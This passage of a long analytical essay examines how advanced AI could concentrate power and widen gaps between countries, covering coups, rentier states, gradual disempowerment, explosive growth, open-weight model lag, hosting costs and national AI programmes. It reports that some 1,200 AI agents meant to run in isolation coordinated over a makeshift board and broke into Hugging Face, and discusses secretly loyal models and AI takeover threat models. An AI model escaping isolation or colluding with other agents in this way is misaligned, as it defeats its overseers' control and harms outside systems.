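His central case has a delay of 10 years and growth of 18% a year under full automation. If growth would otherwise be about 2%, then b is 0.16 and the factor is e^1.6, or about 5, which matches his result. What happens next depends on the boost:

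| Future | What happens to growth | Income gap caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | stays high everywhere | stays about fivefold |
| Fade | the boost ends, first in the leading economies | closes |
| Singularity | keeps accelerating | keeps growing |
| Convergence | poorer countries grow faster than the leaders | closes |

A delay alone therefore produces inequality without giving anyone control over it. Even in the plateau, poorer countries grow by 18% a year. The model may overstate their growth, though. Rasmus Andersen, whose comments appear in the longer version of *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, points out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. The few that caught up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and AI may close that route. Latham-Proença accepts that his assumption is probably too optimistic.

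### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a few people could seize a state. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A small group that wants to seize power needs many others to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials. (empirical)
2. AI will become able to do those people's work. (empirical)
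3. A small group could control this AI, either through exclusive access to the best models or because the models are loyal to its leaders, openly or in secret. (empirical)
4. The people who would normally resist will have no comparable AI. (empirical)

Therefore, a few people could take over a state and keep it without anyone else's consent.

Recent history supports the premise about cooperation. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, where lawmakers voted within hours to end it. The constitutional court later partly credited the quick end to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed drones would carry out such orders fully unless someone had designed them not to.

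It is less certain that plotters could rely on their AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Exclusive access has also been brief so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June OpenAI had a model with similar hacking abilities, although companies do keep some models internal.

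Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mainly about countries that lead in AI, so the implications for other countries are an inference. A group that took over the American government could disable the courts and Congress, which now give foreign users some indirect protection. After the June order on Anthropic's models, a customer could at least sue, and the government lifted the order within three weeks.

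A president in a poorer country might also buy surveillance systems, drones and AI administrators, and then rule without the cooperation of the army and the civil service. This could be easier than a coup in Washington because fewer institutions could prevent it. But if the systems run on the supplier's computers, the supplier can switch them off, so the president would depend on a foreign company and its government instead of on local generals. For the population, this would be close to the colonial pattern of rule through local intermediaries.

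### Rulers who no longer need taxpayers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that elected governments and ordinary companies could abandon most people without any coup:

1. Governments and companies invest in people because people's work brings in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their power. (empirical)
2. AI and robots will do nearly all work better and more cheaply. (empirical)
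3. Governments will then live mainly on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers. (empirical)
4. People whose work has no value will be unable to force governments to look after them. (empirical)

Therefore, powerful organisations will stop investing in most people.

They add that whoever owns a lot of capital at that moment will keep their advantage. Today, a rich investor has to find and persuade talented people, some of whom become rivals. If money can buy any number of AI workers better than the best human, a newcomer with talent but no money can't compete.

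Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get their income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens' work. This evidence is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom they quote, attribute such differences to how seriously rulers take threats to their survival. Resource income therefore removes one reason for rulers to look after their people, but it doesn't remove their fear of them. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the last premise, which requires something like the automated police and armies of the coup argument.

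Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. If AI works like oil, its effect on a country will depend heavily on the quality of the country's institutions when the money arrives.

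Drago and Laine doubt that rich countries would pay a basic income to foreigners. Rich countries would also have little economic reason to admit migrants, so the world could become "a global caste system based on country of birth". Fewer migrants would mean less money sent home. The World Bank put such transfers to low- and middle-income countries at about $685 billion in 2024.

Extending the argument to countries like Malawi is again an inference. Malawi would collect very little tax on AI profits made in California, so its rulers could not grow rich without their citizens. They would still need farmers and traders, but might have less to spend on them. The danger is greater where a government already gets part of its revenue from minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day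 in 2024. If imported machines dug the ore and guarded the mines, the government would need its citizens even less, whether or not it had a frontier model of its own.

### Institutions that stop responding to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not assume that anybody wants to seize power or neglect the public. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. (empirical)
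2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI. (empirical)
3. Systems that need people less will respond to them less. (empirical)
4. The systems influence one another, so as one drifts away from human interests it will tend to pull the others with it. (empirical)

Therefore, people could permanently lose influence through a series of small steps, each of which seemed sensible.

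The usual remedy for lost wages, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, illustrates the fourth premise. It would keep people from starving, but it would also weaken their position as voters, because they would depend on the government for money while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues think that, in this scenario, much of the power could pass to AI systems whose work is too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, including their owners. If so, an elite with early control of AI would have great power for a time, then lose influence like everyone else.

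*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is fair because mass unemployment could lead to unrest or new laws long before machines had replaced everybody. It is weaker if governments fear that a rival country will keep developing AI.

The process might be slower in poor countries, for a reason Latham-Proença gives in a different context. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year. Replacing a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle would save the employer $15,000, but replacing one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, would lose the employer $48,000. Latham-Proença doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that slower automation, while keeping Malawi poor, would preserve some of its people's influence over their government because their work would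 still be needed.

Government offices may be an exception, because software is much cheaper than robots. A ministry could use a foreign model to draft laws and decide benefit claims decades before machines replaced the country's farmers. Citizens could still vote, but the ministers they elected might be unable to explain or change the decisions.

### What happened after the Industrial Revolution

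Industrial countries turned an early lead into control over others. According to *Imperialism*, a chapter in a college textbook, European dominance grew from about 35% of the globe to over 80% during the nineteenth century. The chapter attributes this growth to faster communications, better weapons and protection from tropical diseases.

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead and failed. Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization* explains that skilled mechanics could not legally leave the country until 1825, and that exporting textile machinery was illegal until 1843. Many workers left anyway. The historian Frank Garmon recounts that when the English cloth manufacturer Henry Wansey visited an American cotton factory in 1794, he found machines that its workers had built there from British models. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that the bans became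 increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

The countries that copied Britain's industrialization fastest, such as Belgium, Germany and the United States, governed themselves. Colonies could not choose their own tariffs or industrial policy, so they gained much less from the spread of industrial technology. Most became independent, India in 1947 and Mali and the Congo in 1960, but by then the Congo had been ruled by Belgium or its king for 75 years. Mali's income gap with Britain is still far larger than it was in 1800. This precedent suggests that an early technological lead does not bring permanent political control, but that such control can last for generations and income gaps can persist after it ends.

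Empires also needed the people they ruled. Britain governed India largely through Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks. After sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in 1946, British officials could not be sure how much longer other Indians in their service would obey. For AI to produce a more lasting empire, it would have to replace these local helpers, or improve so quickly that nobody could catch up by copying. Its owners might also need to enforce secrecy much better than the Board of Trade did.

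### AI that speeds up its own improvement

The best reason to expect AI to differ from the Industrial Revolution is that AI may increasingly do AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Chan's colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

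Whether this leads to runaway progress depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. In the usual formulation, each doubling of all the research effort so far makes AI software 2^r times as effective. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

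A small delay would then matter much more. If progress were ten times faster, a laboratory six months behind would be missing five years of progress at today's pace.

The estimates of r rest on limited data, and other constraints may well slow progress. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop alone does not determine how fast something grows.

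### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Better AI would still have to become control over the world's resources. Davidson describes a peaceful way in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once machines can do all work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output. A larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

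Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading together, has 40%. With k = 1/600 and time in years, the leader's output grows tenfold in nine years, from 60 to 600, while everyone else's grows from 40 to 100. The leader then has 86% of the total. Less than a year later, at 9.9 years, it has 98%. In year 10 the formula gives infinite output, which means that some physical limit must have stopped the process before then.

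The same formula works against a leader that starts with less than half of world output, provided the others trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.

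Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) reach a far less dramatic result in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*. In their model, transformative AI leaves the United States with 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China with 16.9%. They model AI as a rapid rise in capital's share of income, so their result does not test what self-improving AI would do. They call this outcome long-run American economic hegemony, although a quarter of world output is far short of the majority a country would need under Davidson's formula.

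### Copying, competition and physical limits

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could use AI to outgrow the world. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as DeepSeek did with American training methods. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. If German workers used instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in German factories, the robots and much of the knowledge would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion.

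A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI had replaced the people who know the secrets, because there would be no human spies among the AIs doing the research. The commenter also thinks it would be easy to stop the AI from leaking. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against that, since OpenAI's agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them.

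Competition makes blocking even harder, because a company that refuses to sell abroad loses customers to its rivals. Davidson sees two ways around this. A small group that had carried out a coup could forbid such sales, or the United States and its allies could jointly withhold technology from authoritarian countries. Davidson does not discuss the second possibility in terms of the Global South, but a bloc formed against China could unintentionally leave countries there behind. India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia belong to neither camp, and under the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 they would have faced limits on chips, as would some countries friendlier to Washington.

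Physical limits are the strongest argument against a takeover by a single company. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive buildings and equipment. To exceed that in the nine months before rivals caught up, a company starting with $1 trillion would need to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year for the period just after AI matches humans, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that AI might be far beyond human level by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

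In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against such growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of explosive growth. Bottlenecks also strengthen some countries' position. If AI needs copper, factories and workers, Vietnam and the Congo have something to sell, at least until robots can replace the workers.

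Even a country that outgrew the others would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others could then catch up. Davidson argues that the leading country could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead. This is the clearest account of how a temporary lead could become permanent, but it depends on industry in space that does not exist.

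### Elites and human evolution

Harari claims in Foreign Policy that American and Chinese elites could determine the course of human evolution. Besides advanced AI and a lasting lead, they would need a way to make changes that parents pass on to their children. Children do not inherit a parent's brain implant, or the edited blood cells used in the sickle-cell treatment that Britain approved in 2023. An elite would need to change embryos, eggs or sperm safely and at a great many points in the genome, because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on traits such as intelligence.

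Existing methods fall far short of this. The scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited a single gene in twin girls, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Parents can choose among embryos using genetic scores, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Harari's other examples, discipline and spirituality, are harder to measure than intelligence.

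AI could help find the relevant genes, but it could not shorten the experiment much, because researchers would have to wait for the children to grow up to learn whether they were healthy and disciplined. The changes would then have to spread through a population in which around 130 million children are born each year. Even a million edited births a year would be less than 1% of that total, and most parents in Lagos or Dhaka would still have children in the ordinary way.

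## How far open-weight models and domestic computing reduce dependence

A supplier can switch off a model only while the supplier is the one running it. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it cannot disable the copies people have since downloaded. The main objection to the fear of concentrated access is that if every country can hold a copy of a model nearly as good as the best, neither the United States nor China gains much by threatening to end remote access.

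The objection is right about the downloaded copy, but having one does not end a country's dependence. The model may be too weak for the task or too expensive to run, and a country that runs one still needs other things from abroad.

### The present lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding how much earlier a public closed model, one whose owner keeps the weights, first reached it. It uses an index that keeps scores comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to run Chinese models is therefore about three months further behind.

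Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, and that the gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag can be longer for particular skills.

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag behind public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | the best at each date | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, China | 93 days |
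| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Ergo, United States | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, China | 6 to 7 months |
| Following furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | the best tested | about 7 months |

A model can match the best models on one task and be far behind on another. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's launch figures, Kimi scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a test that requires rebuilding whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5% and a commercial rival 65%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, writing that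 nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

The lag also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Twenty-nine days later, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index, by three points. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models probably explain most of that change, though the index's tests also change between versions. None of these figures covers models that companies use only internally, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer.

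### Where a few months matter

The Kenyan clinics in the field experiments used GPT-4o, and the Nigerian schools used GPT-4. A late version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch AI's index, while gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, scores 141. A country can therefore already host a model that is generally more capable than those used in the experiments, although the index does not measure how well a model teaches English in Benin City. For basic exercises such as practising the past tense, pupils lose very little by using a model several months behind the newest.

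The lag costs more as tasks get longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, and Mozilla puts the open-weight lag at 4.4 months. The closed models can then handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

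If the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model completes tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. The difference will be noticeable to a software company in Bangalore that competes for large projects, but hardly to a clinic that wants a second opinion on a prescription.

Cyber defence is different because the defender faces an opponent who may have a better model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identifies GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in this field. In October it scored 160, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, and 171 for the best public models. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the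 frontier, analysis finds* (2026). India's CERT-In waited nearly seven months for Mythos. On these figures, it would have gained nothing by waiting for an open-weight equivalent instead, because there was still none in October.

Publishers may also withhold hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from its model's training data before releasing the weights, and that the model's score on an internal test of writing working attacks fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot had good reason to do this, because a publisher cannot count on a downloaded model to keep refusing dangerous requests. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. Leaving the knowledge out is therefore the surest protection. But defenders also get the weaker model, and there is no programme through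 which they can apply for the stronger one.

### What one server costs

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. One trillion weights at one byte each take about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, and a standard server has eight chips, which gives

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

The remaining 128 gigabytes have to hold the users' conversations while the model works on them, so one server is the bare minimum. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the server costs

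8 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $175,000 a year.

That price is now far too low for newer chips, and the best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, no longer fits, with 2.8 trillion weights. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the file size as 5.6 terabytes in the usual format and about 1.4 terabytes after compression to half a byte per weight, which tends to reduce accuracy somewhat. Even the compressed version needs a server with newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists late-November rental prices of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

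| Model | Memory it needs (gigabytes) | Server | Memory available (gigabytes) | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 | eight H200 | 1,128 | $175,000, at the assumed $2.50 |
| Ergo, 1.1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1,100 | eight B200 | about 1,440 | $667,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, half a byte per weight | 1,400 | eight B300 | about 2,300 | $760,000 |

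How many people one server can serve depends on the software, the length of the answers and how many requests arrive together, so any number is a rough estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured 77 tokens a second for the remote service. Suppose the server can answer 40 requests at once at that speed, or 3,080 tokens a second in total. Suppose also that an official asks 20 questions in an eight-hour day, and that each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The server could then serve

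3,080 × 28,800 seconds / 40,000 tokens ≈ 2,200 officials.

Requests bunch together at busy times, so it would be safer to plan for half that number, at a cost of about $690 per official per year. If the server could answer 80 requests at once, that cost would halve.

Remote access to the same model is much cheaper. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Over 250 working days, 1,100 officials would receive 11 billion tokens. If they also sent 11 billion, the bill would be $132,000, about a sixth of the cost of hosting. Hosting costs more mainly because the ministry's server is idle at night and at weekends, while Moonshot can fill its machines with customers from other time zones. Under these assumptions, hosting would become cheaper only if the ministry kept its server about two-thirds busy, day and night.

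The extra $628,000 a year is effectively an insurance premium. The customs system in the earlier example lost $20 million for each day without service, so the premium equals its losses from about 45 minutes of downtime. That is well worth paying for the customs system, but poor value for an office that uses AI to summarise letters.

A ministry could also protect itself more cheaply by keeping a copy of the compressed model, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. It could go on using the remote service and rent a server only if the service ended. This would shorten the time needed to replace the service, which matters a great deal to whether a threat to cut it off works. The plan would fail if staff had never tested the copy, or if every other ministry wanted to rent chips in the same week.

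### What still comes from abroad

The chips come from abroad, but an export ban would stop only new deliveries. Chips already in the country would keep running for years, so a ban is a far weaker threat than losing remote access.

Future chips could change this. Gomes wants to make open-weight models safer by building controls into the hardware, such as chips that record large training runs or verify their own location. Governments could use location checks to catch smugglers, but a chip that works only in approved places would bring back Harari's kill switch, even for a country with its own copy of the weights. Gomes proposes an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but this would help only if no single government could send commands to the chips.

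New models come from abroad too, and companies can stop publishing them. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only remotely. Alibaba published the weights of one large Qwen model in July 2025 but offers the later Qwen 3.6 Plus only remotely. Amazon has moved the other way, publishing the weights of Ergo. Governments could also restrict publication. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If publication stopped, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind the newest models each month.

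People who download a model also don't learn how the publisher made it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A health ministry can adapt and test such a model, but it can't inspect what the model learned or repeat the training.

Finally, the server may belong to a foreign cloud company, which can switch off a copy of Kimi even though Moonshot cannot. Only a server whose operator is subject to the country's own law removes both risks.

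### The four parts of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to run and govern the AI it relies on under its own law. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, divide it into four parts:

- **Data:** who collects, stores and manages the data that models learn from and use.
- **Compute:** the chips, servers and cloud services.
- **Models:** the ability to build, adapt and update them.
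- **Norms:** whether the models' languages, values and rules suit the country.

Singh and Sengupta combine the parts into an index,

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N,

where D, C, M and N measure control over data, compute, models and norms on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1 and express a government's priorities. Each further dollar spent on a part buys less than the one before. The model term M also contains the product D × C, so chips and data are worth more together. If a country has 0.8 for data and 0.1 for compute, the product is 0.08. Raising compute to 0.5 makes it 0.4, but the same increase in compute would add nothing in a country without usable data. The practical advice is to spread spending so that the last dollar achieves equally much in every part.

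The product is a useful idea, but the weighted sum is misleading about the risk of shutdowns. With equal weights, a country with complete control over its data and norms but none over compute and models scores 0.5, although a foreign supplier could stop all of its AI in a day. The weakest part matters more than the average for that risk. Singh and Sengupta find that India has a foothold in data, compute and norms but is weaker in models, and that it lacks a coordinated way to control how models change after release.

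### Four programmes

Programmes that carry the label differ in size by a factor of thousands.

| Programme | Budget | Computing | What it has produced or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | about $1.14 billion | 34,381 chips | subsidised chip time; Indian language models |
| Latam-GPT | about $550,000 | mostly rented | one regional model, February 2026 |
| Brazil's AI plan, 2024–2028 | 23 billion reais, about $4 billion | a larger national supercomputer | loans and grants, mostly to companies |
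| Cassava's data centres | up to $720 million | 12,000 chips planned | sites in five African countries |

**India.** The government approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts 34,381 chips at 14 cloud providers. At the H100's release price, they would cost $1.17 billion, more than the mission's whole five-year budget. The mission could afford this many because private companies own the chips and the state pays part of the rent for researchers and start-ups. One start-up, Sarvam AI, got the use of 4,096 chips and in February 2026 presented two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion weights, about a twenty-seventh as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a real gain where India was weakest, but it is small beside the frontier, since the mission's budget of about $230 million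 a year is roughly a three-thousandth of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on computing in 2026.

**Latin America.** The Chilean research centre CENIA led the work on Latam-GPT with institutions from across the region. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on Latin American text, at first in Amazon's cloud. The project's entire budget would not cover a year's rent for the server needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The project gives the region its own data collection and people who know how to adapt a large model, but it adds no computing capacity and inherits the limits of a foreign model from 2024.

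**Brazil.** The Brazilian plan of July 2024 has by far the most public money of the four, but about 60% is for innovation in companies and only a quarter for infrastructure. The government promised one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. By the end of 2025 it had expanded the country's existing machine, Santos Dumont, to just under 20 petaflops (a measure of calculations per second), while the fifth-ranked computer in the world had more than 500. The plan may still do a lot for Brazilian companies, which need AI services more than a top-ranked supercomputer.

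**Africa.** Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. African courts have more authority over an African operator than over an American company's cloud region. But the chips are still American, and a US government development agency put $300 million into Cassava's subsidiary Africa Data Centres. According to Syed and colleagues, this investment created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. At $3 million a job, subsidising data centres is an expensive way to create employment.

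The Gulf states are planning on a larger scale. Syed and colleagues report plans for up to five gigawatts and 2.5 million Nvidia chips at the Stargate UAE campus. The campus will make the United Arab Emirates an important host for computing, but the country will still depend on American companies because OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in the project.

### Water and electricity

Syed and colleagues calculated how much power and water a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips would use in four countries, and the resulting emissions. The cluster would need up to 2.35 megawatts, including cooling and other losses. Emissions depend on how each country generates its electricity, and water use depends on the climate and the cooling system. The water figures below assume evaporative cooling, which uses the most water.

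| Location | Water (million litres a year) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

The same work would emit 1,647 tonnes in Oregon and 412 in Sweden. Bangladesh would cut the work's emissions by 97% by renting computers in Sweden. Kenya has geothermal and hydroelectric power, so computing there emits hardly more than computing in Oregon.

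The 34.3 million litres of water that Syed and colleagues regard as alarming in a country as dry as the Emirates is only as much as about 190 people there use in a year, at 500 litres a day each. Immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a liquid, would cut that amount by 98%. Water becomes a serious problem at the scale of Stargate UAE. If all five gigawatts used evaporative cooling, the campus would need about 73 billion litres a year, as much as 400,000 residents use.

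Electricity is scarcer than water for most emerging economies. A single server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Running at that level all year in an inefficient building, it would use about 160,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 800 Kenyans use. That is acceptable if the server helps a few thousand officials or clinicians, but harder to defend if it sits idle most of the time. In sub-Saharan Africa, 600 million people have no electricity. Nearly everyone in Bangladesh has it, but the supply is unreliable and more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year. The country's AI policy calls for buying chips centrally but does not cover where to put them.

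Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise sovereignty, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. This is true but not very informative, because maximising one goal usually means compromising on others. A more useful conclusion from the numbers is that hosting models for essential services takes a few servers and does little environmental harm, while training frontier models takes power stations.

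### Small specialised models

Many tasks do not need a giant model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal. The model runs on the phone, so nobody can cut the service off. A general model with three billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and also fits on many phones. The larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H200 GPU, which would cost about $22,000 a year at $2.50 an hour.

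*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes building most AI this way. A small general model splits each question into parts and sends them to specialist models, such as one for law and one for biochemistry. Each specialist has learned from an explicit map of its field, such as a database of drug interactions, from which a program can generate any number of correct exercises. Only the specialists needed for a question have to run, which saves energy.

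The design would suit a country with little compute, but it is an untested proposal. Belova and colleagues concede that small models trained on good material often recall facts well but fail to reason deeply, and they hope the exercises will correct this. Their best examples come from geometry and formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Writing the map for maternal health in rural Malawi would take doctors' time, which is even scarcer in the country than chips. For now, small models suit narrow tasks that many people repeat, but using them for open-ended questions is risky.

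### Are national models a waste of money?

In May 2025 Sarvam released an earlier model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral. The American investor Deedy Das mocked it for having 23 downloads in two days. Downloads in the first two days are a poor measure of a model's value, but the criticism behind the joke deserves an answer. It is that a national model is usually worse than a free foreign one at release and falls further behind afterwards, while the money could have paid for teachers, electricity or better data.

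Sadki addresses a milder version of the argument to health ministries. He thinks most developing countries cannot become independent in hardware but can in models, because they can download them. He advises these countries to invest in their workforce and its local knowledge, and to judge AI by the cost of each task it completes successfully. Sadki's foundation trains health workers, so he has an interest in this advice, but the hosting figures support him. One per cent of the IndiaAI budget, about $11 million, would rent fifteen of the B300 servers for a year, enough to serve about 16,000 officials.

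Training from scratch makes more sense for languages such as Chichewa, which foreign developers have little reason to serve well. Even then, a country can often adapt an open-weight model for much less, as CENIA did. The better argument for doing some training at home is that it produces people who understand how models work. A country needs them anyway to adapt the models it downloads and to notice when one gives worse answers than it should. A public project can also let others study how a model was made. A Swiss consortium released the data and training code for its national model along with the weights, though it could train the model on public supercomputers that Switzerland, a rich country, already had.

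A government could settle much of the dispute before it spends the money by comparing the best open-weight models, adapted versions of them and any national model on the same test questions. It could use the private questions that help a ministry monitor its model, if they covered the country's own languages, laws, crops and diseases. If the national model did not score highest, the questions would still help the government choose its next foreign model.

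## Bargaining over data and agreements on shared access

A ministry can rent a server and run a downloaded model without anyone's permission, but it needs bargaining power to make a foreign company pay for data or a foreign government promise continued access to the best models. In his 2019 essay for Foreign Policy, Harari wrote that countries that had fallen behind in AI could either join the race or regulate it.

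Harari doubted that a smaller country could build its own Google or Baidu, but thought that the European Union or the countries of South America's Southern Cone might manage it together. Latam-GPT, with its budget of about $550,000, is a very modest version of that idea. Harari also advised latecomers to work on what the leaders had neglected, especially tools that let individuals monitor companies and governments. Brazilian volunteers had already built one in 2016: Rosie, a program that flagged suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. Such tools are cheap and useful, but they give Brazil no bargaining power with Google.

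The second option includes both laws on dangerous technologies, such as autonomous weapons, and payment for data. Harari argued that technology companies should pay for the data they collect, just as mining companies pay the countries where they dig up iron ore. Data-exporting countries could form an organisation to get a better price.

### A cartel for data

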